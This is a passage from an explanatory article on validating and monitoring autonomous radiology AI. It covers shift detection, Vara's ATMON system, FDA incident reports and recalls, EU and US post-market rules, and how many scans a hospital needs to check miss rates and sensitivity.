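7. If the images still differ, compare the scores again. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, the method reports a change in both prevalence and images. Otherwise it reports a change in the images only.

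The two comparisons complement each other. On mammograms, with 250 examinations in the new set, comparing scores detected 25% of the scanner changes, while comparing images detected at least 80%, whichever trained network was used. Comparing scores was better at detecting changes in prevalence, where comparing images detected fewer than half on average.

Roschewitz's team tested the whole method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They simulated each shift in the data 200 times by drawing samples with, for example, a different share of Philips scans.

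| Simulated change | Size of the new sample | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or source of the images | 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations | 89% |
| Prevalence and images together | 1,000 images | 85% |

Mixed changes were the hardest to identify, and the method recognized only 75% to 77% of them on PadChest, the Spanish X-ray collection. These changes are probably common in real hospitals. For instance, a new emergency department brings both sicker patients and its own machines.

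The method can't separate a change of scanner from a change of patients, because both alter the images. Its creators suggest adding information from the image files, such as the patients' ages. The tests also gave false alarms in about 5% of samples with no shift, and somewhat more often on mammograms. At the 5% rate, a hospital that tested a new batch every day would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

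The method could also give the wrong result when a new scanner changes the scores. If the scanner lowers every score, step 4 may attribute the drop to a fall in prevalence. Resampling would then make the scores match, and the method would wrongly report a change in both prevalence and the scanner. The hospital might then raise its threshold, as it should when disease becomes rarer, even though the new scanner's lower scores call for a lower threshold. The published tests provide little evidence about this risk, because most of the simulated scanner changes on mammograms hardly affected the scores. The mammography network also estimated breast density rather than detecting cancer, so the tests don't show whether the method would work where only six women in 1,000 have cancer.

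The speed of monitoring also matters. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day needs five days to collect the 500 used in a test. If the software clears 20% of them, it will have issued 100 normal reports before the test runs.

### ATMON, the monitoring system behind Vara's certificate

Vara monitors autonomous use with a system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to Vara's announcement, ATMON sets and monitors an operating point for each site, and tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals. In a longer account, Vara also lists the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. If any signal goes outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019 and built ATMON on that experience.

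The company has not published the limits, and neither the text of the certificate nor an independent test of ATMON appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large a change must be, or how long it must last, before radiologists take over.

The design addresses known problems. The Swiss study showed that using one threshold for three makes of machine can cause problems, and in London, thresholds based on old data led to far too many women being recalled. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* reports that the performance of a system from other developers, tested only in simulation on old mammograms, varied by scanner model. It suggests that users consider thresholds specific to the site and scanner, and calls for monitoring. However, Vara refers to an operating point for each site, and a site with two makes of machine may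 need two.

A site that tracks its hardware should notice a replaced scanner on the first day, and its recall rate should soon show a large rise in false alarms. The cancer detection rate is a much weaker safeguard. A site that screens 2,000 women a month would find about 12 cancers in that time. If the software began to clear one in ten of those by mistake, the site would find about 11, a drop it couldn't distinguish from chance. The site would need roughly 130,000 screenings, or more than five years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

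Vara can better detect faults that affect every site, such as a bad software update. Its products process more than 250,000 screenings a month, so if cancer detection fell by a tenth at every site, about two weeks of screenings could reveal the drop. A drop at a single site would be too small to notice in the combined figures.

Muff compares the arrangement to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots when conditions become difficult. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that enough radiologists are still available to take over. At a site where the software clears 60% of mammograms, a return to full reading would suddenly give the radiologists two and a half times as many to read. A programme that had reduced its staff might not manage this. Somebody would also have to decide whether to re-read the mammograms that the software cleared between the start of the problem and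 the alarm. Vara's public descriptions don't mention these mammograms.

Vara also offers ATMON to customers who use its software only to assist radiologists. Because radiologists at those sites read every mammogram, researchers could test whether ATMON issues an alert when the software starts to miss cancers that the radiologists find. They can't use PRAIM for this because, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, it compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported reading. MedTech Dive also reports that Vara funded PRAIM.

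### Why a missed finding rarely becomes an incident report

Regulators also depend on reports of individual failures. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving a medical device. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

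Suppose autonomous software clears the X-ray of the man with the cough, and his tumour is found a year later. For the error to be reported, a doctor has to reopen the old X-ray, a radiologist has to decide that the tumour was visible, and somebody has to notice that software issued the normal report. That person then has to consider the miss a reportable fault and take the time to report it. If each of these five steps happened half the time, about 3 in 100 such misses would be reported.

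It is hard to tell whether a miss counts as a malfunction. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues imagine software that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a healthy patient. This may not be a fault, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the software gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. The fault is visible only across the group, while the reporting system handles one case at a time. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that promises 97% sensitivity could argue that the product is working as described when it misses 3 in 100 cases of disease.

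Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* takes the opposite view, that a cancer missed by cancer-detection software should be reportable because the patient could die. The consultancy blames the shortage of reports on manufacturers who don't take reporting seriously and on doctors who don't know how to report or find the FDA's website too clumsy. Both explanations are probably right. Better forms would produce more reports of errors that doctors notice, but doctors can't report a missed tumour if nobody has seen it.

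According to a report in the FDA's database, a patient had a normal result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, which calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain and went urgently for further treatment after another CT scan showed that the earlier result was wrong. The company investigated and blamed one of its human analysts, not the software. The miss was discovered and reported because the patient soon became ill and had another scan of the same organ, whereas a patient with a missed slow-growing lung tumour would not have symptoms that prompt another scan so soon.

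### What the American databases contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 incident reports from 2010–2023 to 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. Two products outside radiology, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the reports (63%). Only two reports concern software that triages radiology scans.

Hardian Health's later count includes 83 triage products, none with any reports. The two counts conflict, perhaps because they matched products to reports differently, but the number of reports is tiny either way. A single study in Wisconsin found 27 bleeds that Aidoc's triage software missed. Hardian Health also counts 244 standalone AI products with no reports or recalls. It describes them all as radiology products, although its table includes 20 for endoscopy and pathology.

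A low number of reports is therefore no evidence of safety. HeartFlow, for example, has more than 100 reports, largely because it reviews its own results and reports possible errors. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so nobody can calculate a rate.

The database is even less useful for comparing hospitals. Babic and colleagues found that the event location field was empty or uninformative in all 943 reports, and the date was missing in 32%. Readers therefore can't use these fields to tell whether a product's failures were concentrated at particular hospitals or on one make of scanner.

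Recalls provide a little more information. In the US, a recall can be anything from correcting software to removing a product from the market. Three analyses give broadly similar recall rates for AI devices.

| Analysis | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recall events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
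| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |
| *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues count 30 recalled devices among the 692 in radiology (4.3%). The radiology devices include scanners with built-in AI as well as software that reads scans. Across all specialties, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Autonomous reporting products are standalone software, so the higher rate has little bearing on them.

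The causes of the recalls are hard to interpret because the studies define their categories differently, and none of the categories shows how many recalls followed a missed disease. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* attributes 75% of the recall events to software problems, such as scans that were lost or sent to several patients' records. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* names software design as the most common root cause, at 42%. Ren's team found that the most common problems were people not using the device as the manufacturer expected (12 devices), problems with running the software (11) and problems with its output (10). Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, which describes the *Early Recalls* study, attributes most recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

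Recalls probably over-represent the failures that are easy to recognise. One scan in the wrong patient's record is enough to prove an integration failure, but a perception failure, such as a slightly higher miss rate for faint nodules, may never produce such a convincing case.

They also don't depend much on incident reports. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. All these analyses start from the FDA's list of devices and end by 2024, so they don't cover ChestLink or Vara's autonomous mode.

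### Pooling results across hospitals

A registry that collects results from many hospitals could reveal problems that individual hospitals have too few patients to detect. If a scanner upgrade made the AI miss one cancer in ten, a site that screens 2,000 women a month would need more than five years to detect the loss, but 20 such sites with the same upgrade could detect it in a little over three months by pooling their results. The registry would have to record the scanner, its software version, and the AI's version and threshold for every examination so that analysts could separate the affected sites from the others.

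The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares imaging AI results with radiologists' reports. This suits assistive and triage products, because a radiologist reports every scan, but a scan cleared by an autonomous product has no radiologist's report. A registry for autonomous products would need second readings of a sample of cleared scans, or a link to later diagnoses. Breast screening programmes already have such links.

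### Post-market rules

European rules require more regular reporting than American ones. The EU Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires the manufacturer of a Class IIb device to update a safety report at least once a year. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if each one is minor. In principle, this addresses faults that are visible only across many incidents. But it works only if somebody records the incidents, and a miss that nobody discovers is not recorded.

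The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. According to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a body of national regulators, an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Class IIb software needs such an assessment, so both ChestLink and Vara's product should qualify. The Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and Vara presents ATMON as its way of providing this. The main dispute will probably be over whether supervising a system's statistics is enough when no human sees the individual scan.

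The central requirement in the United States is to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also submit a quarterly update if they have retrained the software or the conditions of its use have changed substantially. These updates would at least record differences between sites, although manufacturers can report only the changes they know about.

Rules on updates affect how quickly a manufacturer can repair a fault. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out that, if a product can't change after approval, a hospital that finds the product's performance has deteriorated has to stop using it until the manufacturer updates it. The FDA now accepts *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer describe changes in advance and then make them without a new application. *Artificial Intelligence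 in Neurology* warns that changes outside the plan, including retraining at one hospital, may require new validation and alter who is liable.

Manufacturers often update their software but seldom retrain it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions, whereas *Regulating radiology AI medical devices* cites a figure showing that only 2% of AI devices of all kinds reported an update with new data. Most updates therefore probably don't adapt the network to new scanners or patients, so a hospital can't assume that the latest version was trained on data from its own.

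## Designing a local test that would reveal a shift

A hospital that can't be sure the vendor's data covers its own scanners and patients has to test the software itself before letting it report alone. Radiology societies broadly agree on this. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, advise hospitals to test software on their own scans even if it has a CE mark, and the American College of Radiology gives a quality designation to practices that test AI locally and monitor it.

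However, these societies mostly have in mind software that works alongside a radiologist. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against storing or passing on AI results that no qualified physician has reviewed. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) says autonomous AI is neither permissible nor well supported by evidence at present, although Oxipit thinks British rules allow it under some conditions. A national commission has since published a blueprint for regulation, which the College's *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* supports. A hospital that wants autonomous reporting therefore has to adapt advice meant for assistive products.

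### Deciding what the software may do

Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day on three machines and expects software to clear 20 of them. The hospital first writes down which X-rays the software may report, for example those of adults who can stand and were referred by a family doctor. It then lists the findings that would be clinically significant if missed, and decides how many such misses it would accept, say one in 1,000 cleared X-rays. The American College of Radiology wants practices to agree on such criteria before the evaluation. Otherwise, staff who have seen the misses may be tempted to decide that they didn't matter.

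The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) also recommends recording how well the existing service performs. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether an AI miss rate of one in 1,000 is better or worse than its radiologists' rate.

Next, the hospital needs a list of its scanners, with each one's model, image-processing version and custom settings. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) says British regulations have required providers to keep a similar inventory since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and when they installed it. The hospital also lists groups of patients in whom the software might do worse, such as people over 80 or people who have had chest surgery. The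 failures that ranked highest in its risk analysis can suggest which groups to list first.

In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) propose presenting the results like an antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. The AI's table would give error rates by scanner, imaging protocol and patient group. Empty cells would also be useful, because they would show where the software's performance is unknown.

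### Collecting scans and setting the threshold

The hospital then collects every eligible X-ray from a recent period, say six months, including the blurred ones. A *consecutive* sample like this keeps the local mix of machines, patients and disease, and prevents anyone from leaving out awkward cases. Two radiologists grade the X-rays without seeing the software's results, and a third settles disagreements. Six months would produce about 18,000 X-rays, which would take each of the two radiologists 300 hours to grade at a minute per X-ray, so most hospitals will have to grade fewer.

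The first three months of X-rays are used to set the threshold and the last three to test it, with all of a patient's X-rays in the same part. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar split, in which the mammograms for setting thresholds came from an earlier period and from women who appeared in no other dataset. The earlier period should still be recent, unlike the eight-year-old data used to set the first thresholds in London.

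The hospital needs two parts because a threshold looks better on the scans used to set it than on new ones. Suppose the first part contains 100 abnormal X-rays and the hospital sets the threshold just below the lowest of their scores. The software then misses none of the 100. But a new abnormal X-ray has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so the expected miss rate is about 1%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

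Some hospitals may not be able to change the threshold. Awais and Rehman expect every hospital to test products locally, but they say that whether a hospital can change the threshold depends on the product's specifications. They add that retraining will almost always involve the vendor and a regulator. If the threshold is fixed, the hospital can use all six months for the test.

### Testing each scanner separately

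Pooling results across scanners can hide a faulty one. Suppose half of the hospital's X-rays come from the imaginary scanner that lowers every score by 0.5 and more than doubles the miss rate. The AUC is 0.921 on each scanner and 0.915 when the hospital pools the two, a drop probably too small to prompt an investigation.

Schurz and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. Leaving out women with the densest breasts did not significantly change the AUCs of three mammography systems, but it changed the thresholds enough to flag about 30% more healthy women.

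Klontzas and colleagues also warn that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning. For rare diseases, they favour measures that combine sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged scans that are abnormal. These measures suit software that alerts a radiologist, but they ignore the normal scans correctly left unflagged, which are the scans autonomous software is meant to clear. For each scanner, the hospital should instead calculate sensitivity, the clearance rate and the share of cleared scans with a significant miss, all at the threshold it will use.

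Comparing scores between scanners takes much less work, because it doesn't require any diagnoses. If one scanner lowers scores by half a standard deviation, about 63 scans from each scanner give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This works best where patients go to whichever scanner is free. If the sickest patients all go to one scanner, their illness could account for the difference.

### Which test reveals which cause

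| Cause of failure | Test that reveals it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner lowers every score | Scores and sensitivity for each scanner at the threshold in use | AUC, whether pooled or for each scanner |
| New image processing hides faint disease | Sensitivity for subtle findings on that scanner | Average score, clearance rate |
| Local disease is subtler | Sensitivity by severity in local patients | Clearance rate, or a test on obvious cases |
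| More patients have the disease | Expert reading of a random sample of cleared scans | AUC, sensitivity |
| The software does badly in one group of patients | Error rates for each group | Overall error rate, or any test that excludes the group |
| Scores depend on chest drains | Sensitivity in patients without a drain | Overall AUC at the same hospital |
| Software and radiologists miss the same disease | Blind re-reading, or later diagnoses | Comparison with routine reports |
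| Hospitals define "abnormal" differently | Re-grading under one written definition | Comparison of each hospital's own figures |
| A report goes into the wrong patient's record | A trial run with invented patients, as far as the archive | Tests on old scans, silent trials |
| The vendor changes the network | Running the new version on stored scans | Results from the old version |
| An upgrade changes the images | New scans from the upgraded machine | Stored scans |

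Comparing the software's results with routine radiology reports is the easiest of these tests and probably the most common. In a sample audit for software that detects collapsed lungs, the Royal College of Radiologists counts a negative result as correct if the radiologist's report agrees, and has experts review only the disagreements. The College suggests that even this review may be unnecessary when the aim is to detect a change over time, provided the method stays the same. That is reasonable, but the audit can't count collapsed lungs that both the software and the radiologist miss.

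### How many scans the test needs

If experts re-read n cleared scans and find no significant misses, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. So to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the experts must re-read about 3,000 cleared scans without finding a significant miss. A hospital with 20 cleared X-rays a day would need 150 days to collect that many. If the experts find one miss, they need about 4,700 scans to show the same limit, and if they find two, they need about 6,300.

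Acceptable software will often fail this test because the limit is strict and the test is short. If the software's true miss rate is one in 2,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 scans is only 22%. At one in 10,000, the chance is still only 74%.

Sensitivity requires a different calculation because only abnormal scans count. To estimate a sensitivity of about 98% to within 2 percentage points, the usual approximation gives

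n = 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.02² ≈ 188 abnormal scans

In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, finding 188 cancers takes about 31,000 consecutive examinations. The approximation that gives the figure of 188 is too optimistic when sensitivity is close to 100%. If the software misses 4 of 188 cancers, its observed sensitivity is 97.9%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to 99.4%, so the lower end is more than 3 points below the observed value. Keeping the lower end within 2 points takes about 400 cancers.

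| What the programme wants to know | Cancers | Consecutive examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether sensitivity is 98%, to within about 2 points (approximation) | 188 | 31,000 |
| The same, by the exact calculation | 400 | 67,000 |
| Whether sensitivity is 98% on one scanner and 90% on another | 137 on each | 23,000 on each |
| Whether sensitivity is 98% on one scanner and 95% on another | 590 on each | 98,000 on each |

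The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large differences are fairly easy to find, but most single programmes could not reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 98% to 95%, which means two and a half times as many missed cancers.

Even by the optimistic approximation, a programme with three types of scanner needs 94,000 examinations in total to estimate sensitivity on each type, or 188,000 to estimate it separately for younger and older women as well. At 24,000 screenings a year, reaching 188,000 would take nearly eight years, and some of the scanners would be out of use by then. These totals assume that the groups are equally large. If a scanner takes only one mammogram in ten, the whole programme would have to screen about 310,000 women before that scanner had imaged enough cancers. Estimating sensitivity for each of the 36 combinations of machine and processing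 in the British audit would take at least 1.1 million examinations.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the software performs equally well in six groups and the hospital tests each at the usual 5% level, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one group will look significantly different. The hospital should therefore choose a few important groups in advance and check any other difference on new scans.

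### Making do with fewer scans

*Enrichment* means adding scans with known disease to the test so that the hospital doesn't have to wait for enough cases to occur. For example, a hospital could test the software on 200 mammograms with cancer and 800 without. According to Klontzas and colleagues, studies for regulatory approval commonly use enrichment, and about half of the patients in these studies have the disease.

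The results then need adjusting for the real prevalence of cancer. Suppose the software misses 4 of the 200 cancers and clears 560 of the 800 healthy women. In the test, one in 141 cleared mammograms comes from a woman with cancer. In a programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same software would miss a cancer in about one in 5,800 cleared mammograms.

The software will also look too sensitive if the added cases are all cancers that radiologists found on the mammograms, because those are easier to detect than the ones they missed. The Royal College of Radiologists has an audit template that avoids this problem by starting from patients with lung cancer and looking back at their chest X-rays, including those that radiologists reported as normal. For screening, local records may not be complete enough to do this. In the British mammography study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and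 clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, local records of interval cancers had gaps, so the researchers had to add known cases to match the nationally reported rates.

Enrichment also makes the estimate sensitive to a single unsuspected cancer. If the 800 apparently healthy women are a random sample from 100,000 screenings, each of them represents about 124 women. With 600 known cancers and a 2% miss rate, the hospital would expect 12 misses in the 100,000. If follow-up revealed one unsuspected cancer among the cleared women in the sample, the estimate would rise to more than 130.

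*Reweighting* adjusts results from one mix of patients to fit another. Suppose a shared test set contains 160 obvious cancers and 40 subtle ones, and the software misses 0.6% of the obvious cancers and 31% of the subtle ones. The overall miss rate is 6.7%. A clinic where half the cancers are subtle can give the two groups equal weight and estimate its own miss rate at about 16%, without collecting any cancer cases of its own. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to 7, because half of the estimate now depends on only 40 cases.

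Godau and colleagues found that their prevalence correction still worked when they deliberately made the estimated prevalences slightly wrong, so a hospital doesn't need perfect figures. But no weighting can make up for a scanner that contributed no images to the test set.

Hospitals can also pool their results in a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that each hospital has its own miss rate but that the rates resemble one another. It estimates a hospital's rate as

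w × (the hospital's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate)

where w is the variance between hospitals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. Suppose the average miss rate is 2% and the true rates typically differ from it by 1 percentage point. One hospital has missed 3 of 50 abnormal scans, or 6%. With so few scans, chance alone typically moves the figure by 2 points, so w is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2 and the estimate is 2.8%.

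The model's estimate is usually a better guess than 6%, since three misses could easily be bad luck. But if the hospital has a faulty scanner and its true miss rate is 6%, the estimate will be too low and hide the problem. With 500 abnormal scans and the same 6% miss rate, the estimate would rise to 4.9%. A model built to find shifts should therefore group results by scanner and processing version as well as by hospital, and analysts should also look at the raw rates.

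### Reviewing errors and running silently

Radiologists should review the misses as in an algorithmic audit, and also check some of the scans that the software flagged correctly. In the British study, Google's AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases, but the precise lesion in only 58%. In some of the other cases, the software may have flagged the scan because of something other than the cancer, and a small change in the images or the threshold could then make it miss the cancer.

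If the results are acceptable, the hospital runs the software silently on live examinations. This shows whether every machine sends its images, how many X-rays the software rejects, and whether the clearance rate on each scanner matches the rate in the test. Staff can check the return route by sending invented patients through a copy of the archive. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited trial before full deployment. For autonomous reporting, this might mean one clinic and one scanner, with a radiologist still reading every cleared X-ray the same day.

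### Re-reading a random sample of cleared scans

Once autonomous reporting starts, the hospital must have a radiologist read a random sample of the cleared scans. Awais and Rehman suggest reviewing known safety events and cases where radiologists disagreed with or overrode the software. That is practical advice for assistive software, but it would leave out nearly every cleared scan.

The radiologist re-reading the X-rays shouldn't know which ones the software cleared, because anyone who expects normal X-rays will tend to find them normal. Mixing the cleared X-rays with flagged ones helps prevent this, but the radiologist will still overlook some disease. If the radiologist catches only 80% of the software's significant misses, it takes 3,750 re-readings with no significant miss found, instead of 3,000, to show that the true rate of such misses is below one in 1,000.

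The imaginary hospital's software clears about 7,300 X-rays a year. If the hospital re-reads 5% of them and finds no misses, it can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below one in 120. Re-reading 3,000 with no misses would give the limit it wants, but the hospital would then be doing about 40% of the readings that the software saved.

The hospital can find more misses with the same effort by re-reading a larger share of the scans that scored just below the threshold. Suppose it re-reads all 730 cleared X-rays with the highest scores and a random 5% of the other 6,570. If it finds five misses in the first group and one in the second, it should count the one from the second group 20 times, because it re-read only one in 20 of those scans. That gives an estimate of 25 misses for the year.

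### When to return to full reading

The hospital should decide before launch what will stop autonomous reporting. The American College of Radiology recommends naming in advance who has the authority to take software offline. Some triggers can stop reporting immediately, such as an unlisted scanner, a new processing version or an unexpected clearance rate. A new version of the AI should also be a trigger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises programmes to expect to repeat their validation whenever the vendor supplies one.

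Limits on the miss rate are harder to set. Suppose the hospital re-reads 3,000 cleared X-rays a year and accepts one miss in 1,000, so it expects to find three. If it stops the software at the seventh miss, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 3%. If the miss rate triples, the chance of stopping within a year is about 80%. But at that rate, finding seven misses would take nine months on average, and by then the software would have cleared about 17 patients with significant disease. Random review measures the miss rate well, but it's too slow to be the only alarm.

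The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example for assistive software in which a department looks more closely if disagreement between AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. Each audit would need about 325 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 100 cases in each, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance. The College lets each department set its own sample sizes and limits, which is sensible because departments differ so much, but small departments may choose audits that can detect only large changes.

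### Local tests or a national test set

Testing every product in every hospital would be expensive. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 37% of British radiology departments say AI has increased their workload. It wants a single national monitoring system because each new tool now needs its own local one. The College also argues for shared test sets, in which the true diagnosis is known from biopsy or long follow-up. An independent body could use such a set to check any product, and each update, efficiently. The Swedish VAI.B platform already compares mammography products this way. A national collection could also hold enough cancers to test products on many types of scanner, which no single hospital can do.

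The College adds that the images must exactly match those the software will process in practice, and that somebody must keep the collection up to date. These requirements conflict with the need for long follow-up. If a programme waits three years to learn which women had cancer, its newest fully verified mammograms are three years old, so none of them were taken after an upgrade made last month. Vendors might also tune their products to the test set if they obtained the images, so the body running the test would have to keep the images secret.

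*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, recommends making local validation mandatory whatever approval a product has, and keeping AI as decision support until it performs consistently across settings. Mandatory local testing makes sense for what only a hospital can check, but requiring each hospital to measure sensitivity from scratch would produce hundreds of studies too small to detect a scanner on which the AI's sensitivity is dangerously low.

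Dividing the work between a national body and individual hospitals would probably be better. The national body would measure each AI version's sensitivity by scanner type and disease severity. Each hospital would compare the AI's scores across its own scanners, check that reports reach the right records, run the software without using its results in patient care, and re-read a random sample of the scans it cleared. If a scanner wasn't in the national test set, or produced scores unlike those from the same scanner model in that set, radiologists would keep reading every scan from it.
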